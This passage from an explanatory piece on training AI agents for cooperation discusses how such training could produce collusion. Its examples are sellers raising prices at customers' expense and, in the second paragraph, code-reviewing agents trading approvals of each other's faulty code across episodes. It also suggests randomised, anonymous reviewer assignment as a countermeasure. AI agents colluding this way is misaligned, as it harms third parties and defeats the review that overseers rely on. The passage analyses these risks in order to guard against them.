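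This risk is an inference from the payoffs, because none of the games above includes a third party harmed by the players' cooperation. How easily collusion would arise is also unclear. Advantage alignment uses both sides' rewards, which competitors would normally keep private, and even then it didn't always produce cooperation. But Weis and colleagues' agents didn't need access to each other's rewards, so varied partners and ordinary training might be enough for collusion. To find out, researchers could add customers to a pricing game and measure how much they lose as the sellers train.

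Training across repeated interactions could also weaken oversight. If two agents review each other's code over many tasks, and each gets more reward when its own code passes, each could approve the other's faulty code in exchange for the same treatment. Training on single interactions can't reward this exchange, because the favour is returned in a later episode. A developer who trains on longer series could keep some of that protection by assigning reviewers at random and hiding their identities, so that no agent can return a favour to a particular reviewer. But the same measures would prevent a negotiator from building trust with a supplier, so they suit only relationships in which the agents are supposed to stay independent.
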